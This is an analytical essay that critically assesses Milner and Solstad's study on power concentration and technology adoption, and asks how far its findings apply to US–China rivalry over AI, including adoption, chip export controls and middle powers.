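The choice of route is perhaps better evidence than the speeches, because it provoked political opposition. *Railroads and Reform* (Cermeño, Enflo and Lindvall, 2021) describes how planners moved the trunk lines inland, away from many important towns, and how angry local representatives mocked their "fear of waterways and towns". The planners did this partly for military reasons and partly to develop poorer regions away from the coast. Since both were reasons to build inland, the route doesn't show how much each mattered.

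How much depended on the state is also in some doubt. Milner and Solstad write that Sweden got its first railways only when the state decided to invest, but according to the historical handbook *Sweden*, the first private line opened some months before the first state one. In Berger's figures, private companies had 3,920 kilometres of track by 1880 and the state had 1,956. The private lines were not independent of government policy, however, because the state guaranteed loans that private companies raised abroad.

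The link to concentration is the weakest part of the case. Milner and Solstad write that the Crimean War reduced concentration and so led to the change in policy. But the fall they cite took place between 1845 and 1853, and the war began only in October 1853. The fall was also small, a third of a standard deviation (about 0.013). Multiplied by the main coefficient, it predicts only about 0.45 percentage points of extra growth a year, a very small effect for explaining a change in policy after 25 years of refusals. SYSCON was also the same for every country, yet many others had built their first railways in the 1830s and 1840s.

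The case is much better evidence that a threat from abroad can persuade a reluctant parliament to act. In the formal model's terms, the war raised the chance of a dispute, *p*, while the spread of strength among states, γ, had hardly changed. Sweden kept building even though concentration rose for a time after the war.

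## Applying the finding to AI and to US–China rivalry

Milner and Solstad's data end in 2008 and include no form of artificial intelligence. Anyone who cites the study in an argument about AI is extending its finding, and some claims about AI fit that finding much better than others.

### How other researchers cite the study

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes about AI and great-power competition, has cited the study several times. His Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021), mentions it in two footnotes to a discussion of "threat-based" theories, which hold that foreign threats push states to build the institutions they need for technological success. Ding treats these theories as rivals to his own.

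One footnote describes the study as a recent account of how international competition spurs the spread of military technology. That description is loose, since Milner and Solstad's evidence is about tractors, telephones and other civilian technologies. The other footnote more accurately calls the study an application of Taylor's argument to global waves of adoption. In a 2024 article on the same theory, Ding cites the study in a footnote for the term "technology waves". None of these citations relies on the finding about concentration, so they are not evidence that Ding accepts it or that it shaped his work on AI.

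Ding's own theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and find uses across most of the economy. Ding argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads such a technology most widely, and that this takes decades and depends on having many people with ordinary engineering skills. Many scholars instead think a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new industries. Germany made 90% of the world's synthetic dyes by 1914, but the United States gained more from advances in chemistry because it was the first to establish chemical engineering as a discipline.

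Ding asks why one great power spreads a technology more widely than another, while Milner and Solstad ask why adoption speeds up in many countries at once. SYSCON is the same for the United States and China in any given year, so it cannot explain a difference between them. Arguing that one country will benefit more from AI than the other requires a theory like Ding's.

Ding has two objections to threat-based theories that also apply to Milner and Solstad. First, institutions can stay the same under enormous threats, as German vocational training did through two world wars and an occupation. Second, a threat may explain why a government acts without explaining why it chooses measures that work. In Milner and Solstad's formal model, the government chooses only how much to support a technology, and more support always means more adoption, so the model cannot represent a government that spends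 heavily on the wrong kind of AI training.

Ding's critics think he neglects politics. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Drezner calls the theory in Ding's 2024 book "devoid of politics" because it barely addresses trade-offs or who loses when a technology spreads. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether diffusion can be understood apart from the international system. Milner and Solstad address both subjects, but none of the roundtable's four reviews cites them.

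### China's growth and the concentration of power

Applying the main finding to US–China rivalry requires showing that the rivalry coincides with less concentrated power. On Milner and Solstad's index, China's growth now makes power more concentrated, even though its rise has ended a period in which the United States had no close competitor.

The reason lies in the sum of squared shares, the part of SYSCON that changes when states gain or lose power. Call it H. If state *i*'s share πᵢ rises slightly and every other state's share shrinks in proportion, then

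dH/dπᵢ = 2(πᵢ − H) / (1 − πᵢ).

This is positive whenever πᵢ exceeds H. When SYSCON is at its average of 0.28 and there are about 195 states, H is about 0.083, so a state with more than about 8.3% of the world's power resources raises the index by growing.

China is well above that level. In the edition of the CINC data that Milner and Solstad used, China's score was about 22% in 2012, the last year covered, and the United States' was about 14%. China's score is still high. It has over a sixth of the world's people, makes more than half of the world's steel and uses about a quarter of its energy. Those three components, out of six, would give China a score of about 15% even if it scored zero on the military and urban population components.

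If SYSCON is 0.28 and China's CINC share rises from 22% to 25%, with all other states losing in proportion, the index rises to about 0.30. The main coefficient then implies that adoption worldwide is slower by about 0.7 percentage points a year. If the United States alone loses the three points, the index still rises, to about 0.29, because China's share is already the largest.

Readers may well think CINC overrates China. David Kang and Ding disagree about a similar question in the roundtable. Kang points out that China, with four times the population, could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that a large population also uses up resources. He puts China's economy at about 65% of America's and says the gap in productivity is wider.

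On a measure of power that still ranked the United States first, Chinese gains at American expense would lower concentration, as in the five-state example when a second power caught up with a dominant one. But Chinese gains at the expense of smaller countries could still raise concentration. Milner and Solstad estimated their coefficients with CINC, so the same coefficients may not apply to another measure.

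Milner and Solstad's alternative measures don't support the argument either. The share of resources held by the four strongest states rises as China grows, unless the other three lose as much as China gains. The number of possible great-power coalitions would fall to one if China held more than half of the great powers' resources.

### The Cold War and the chance of a dispute

The closest historical parallel to US–China rivalry is the Cold War, and adoption was slower then. In their appendix, Milner and Solstad add an indicator for the Cold War years to the main model. Adoption was 1.8 percentage points a year slower in those years (standard error 0.2), and the overall average was about 4.3%. The model holds SYSCON constant, so the slowdown is in addition to any effect of concentration. It is also larger than the effect of a typical change in SYSCON in the same model, about 1.2 points.

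Milner and Solstad mention a possible explanation from earlier theories, which hold that two-power systems are less competitive. In these theories, the superpowers' behaviour is easier to predict, and other countries have less reason to spend money on catching up when the leaders are so far ahead.

One period is not enough to establish how rivalry between two powers affects adoption. The Cold War marker also reflects whatever else was unusual about those decades, such as the trade barriers between the blocs. Mobile phones and the internet, which spread very fast, took off in most countries only after the Cold War ended. Still, anyone who cites the study to argue that a contest between two superpowers speeds adoption should mention that the study's only direct estimate for such a period shows slower adoption.

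A defender of the argument can reply that rivalry works through the chance of a dispute, *p*, rather than the spread of strength, γ. Milner and Solstad allow *p* to include the severity of a possible challenge as well as its likelihood. A small risk of a war over Taiwan could then matter a great deal to governments in Washington, Beijing and Tokyo, even if no state's share of power changed. In the model, they would give AI more support as a result.

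This is the most promising way to connect the study to US–China rivalry, but the evidence for it is weaker. It consists of the correlations between disputes and adoption and the case of Sweden's railways, while the study's main result is about concentration. The Cold War is also a problem for this argument, because a dispute between the superpowers could have been catastrophic. The estimate for major powers is too imprecise to show how strongly the United States and China respond to competition.

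### Using AI and building stronger AI

Many arguments about an AI race concern who builds the most capable systems and whether rivalry makes companies and governments hurry. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) describes how the Trump administration, in its action plan "Winning the AI Race", said the winner would gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. According to the essay, however, the United States and China are not following the same path to AI leadership.

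Milner and Solstad's main result is about technology adoption, so it is not evidence about who will build stronger AI first. Applied to AI, their measure of telephone adoption would be something like the number of users per person. A more capable model would not change that figure until more people used AI. Wider use may help pay for further development, but they did not study that link.

Milner and Solstad report in a footnote that they found no link between concentration and invention. They base this on only twenty inventions, spread quite evenly over nearly two centuries. That is too little evidence to refute the claim that rivalry speeds up the development of stronger AI, but the study doesn't support the claim either.

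Other researchers have argued that rivalry speeds up technological development in general, and Ding lists several. Vernon Ruttan argues that countries do not develop general-purpose technologies unless they are fighting a major war or fear one. Linda Weiss argues that the American "national security state" draws on geopolitical rivalry to spur innovation. Anyone arguing that rivalry will bring more powerful AI sooner would need to cite work like this and defend its evidence.

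Even for adoption, AI differs from the technologies in the study. Milner and Solstad write that they measured only technology in physical form, and left out management practices, education and the spread of new ideas. A firm that buys an AI system may have to reorganise its work and retrain its staff before it gains much. AI subscriptions could therefore grow quickly while the changes Ding cares about take decades.

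### Chips, models and the supply of technology

Rivalry can make a government want a technology more while making it harder to get. Milner and Solstad's theory is mainly about demand, but they also discuss supply. They argue that when there are many strong states, those states struggle to agree to withhold a technology, and each can gain by selling it to its rivals' enemies. A few dominant states can agree more easily, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology.

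Milner and Solstad think supply matters most for cutting-edge technology, such as chip-making machines, and for technology closely tied to military equipment. They accept that their theory "might be less applicable" in these cases. For most of the technologies and years they studied, governments did little to restrict transfer, and other countries often got around the restrictions.

Advanced AI chips are much closer to the exceptions than to tractors or telephones. Since 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. It is restricting them because the two countries are rivals, not under an agreement between superpowers as in the nuclear case. The same tension that makes China want AI more therefore also limits its access to the hardware.

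AI models themselves can spread more freely. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training, so that others can download and run them. Some American companies use these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. This fits the argument that rivals find it hard to cooperate to hold back a technology. Competition between Chinese and American suppliers gives users more choice, whatever the two governments intend.

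Some members of Congress have tried to bar Chinese AI from government use, even though the US government wants AI adopted quickly. The formal model cannot represent this combination, because the government in the model chooses a single level of support for a technology regardless of where it comes from. A government may want its citizens to use more AI overall but less of a rival's AI. Whether total use rises then depends on the quality and price of the permitted alternatives.

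Wei and Solingen raise a similar problem for Ding, asking him to consider political "firewalls" against the spread of technology. They also ask why the United States accepted the spread of its technology to China for several decades. SYSCON alone can't explain that, because it measures how power is distributed, not which technologies powerful states choose to share.

### Who decides to use AI

The Swedish state borrowed the money for its main railway lines, chose their routes and had them built. By contrast, private companies develop most of the leading AI models, and other firms and individuals decide whether to use them. A government that feels threatened can buy AI for its own offices and armed forces, but it can't directly make a law firm or a hospital use the technology well.

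The theory is still relevant, because Milner and Solstad think governments often affect adoption most by choosing not to put up barriers. For AI, such barriers could include rules on what software may do in medicine, limits on the use of personal data, or refusals to let companies build data centres. To show the mechanism, a researcher would need a case in which a government lowered one of these barriers because of a foreign threat and AI use then grew faster. A minister's general statement about the race with China would not be enough.

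The countries that build the most advanced AI don't necessarily use it most. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used AI, compared with 28% in the United States. These figures neither support nor contradict Milner and Solstad, who don't try to explain why some countries adopt faster than others. AI's short history also can't test their finding well, because there are only about four yearly values of SYSCON between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2026, and many other things affected AI use in those years.

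The study is more informative about countries like Singapore than about the US and China, since about nine in ten of its observations come from states that were not major powers. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that such middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Milner and Solstad also found that countries responded more strongly to their neighbours' adoption of a technology when power was less concentrated. If China's growth continues to raise SYSCON and the pattern holds for AI, middle powers will follow their neighbours less closely.
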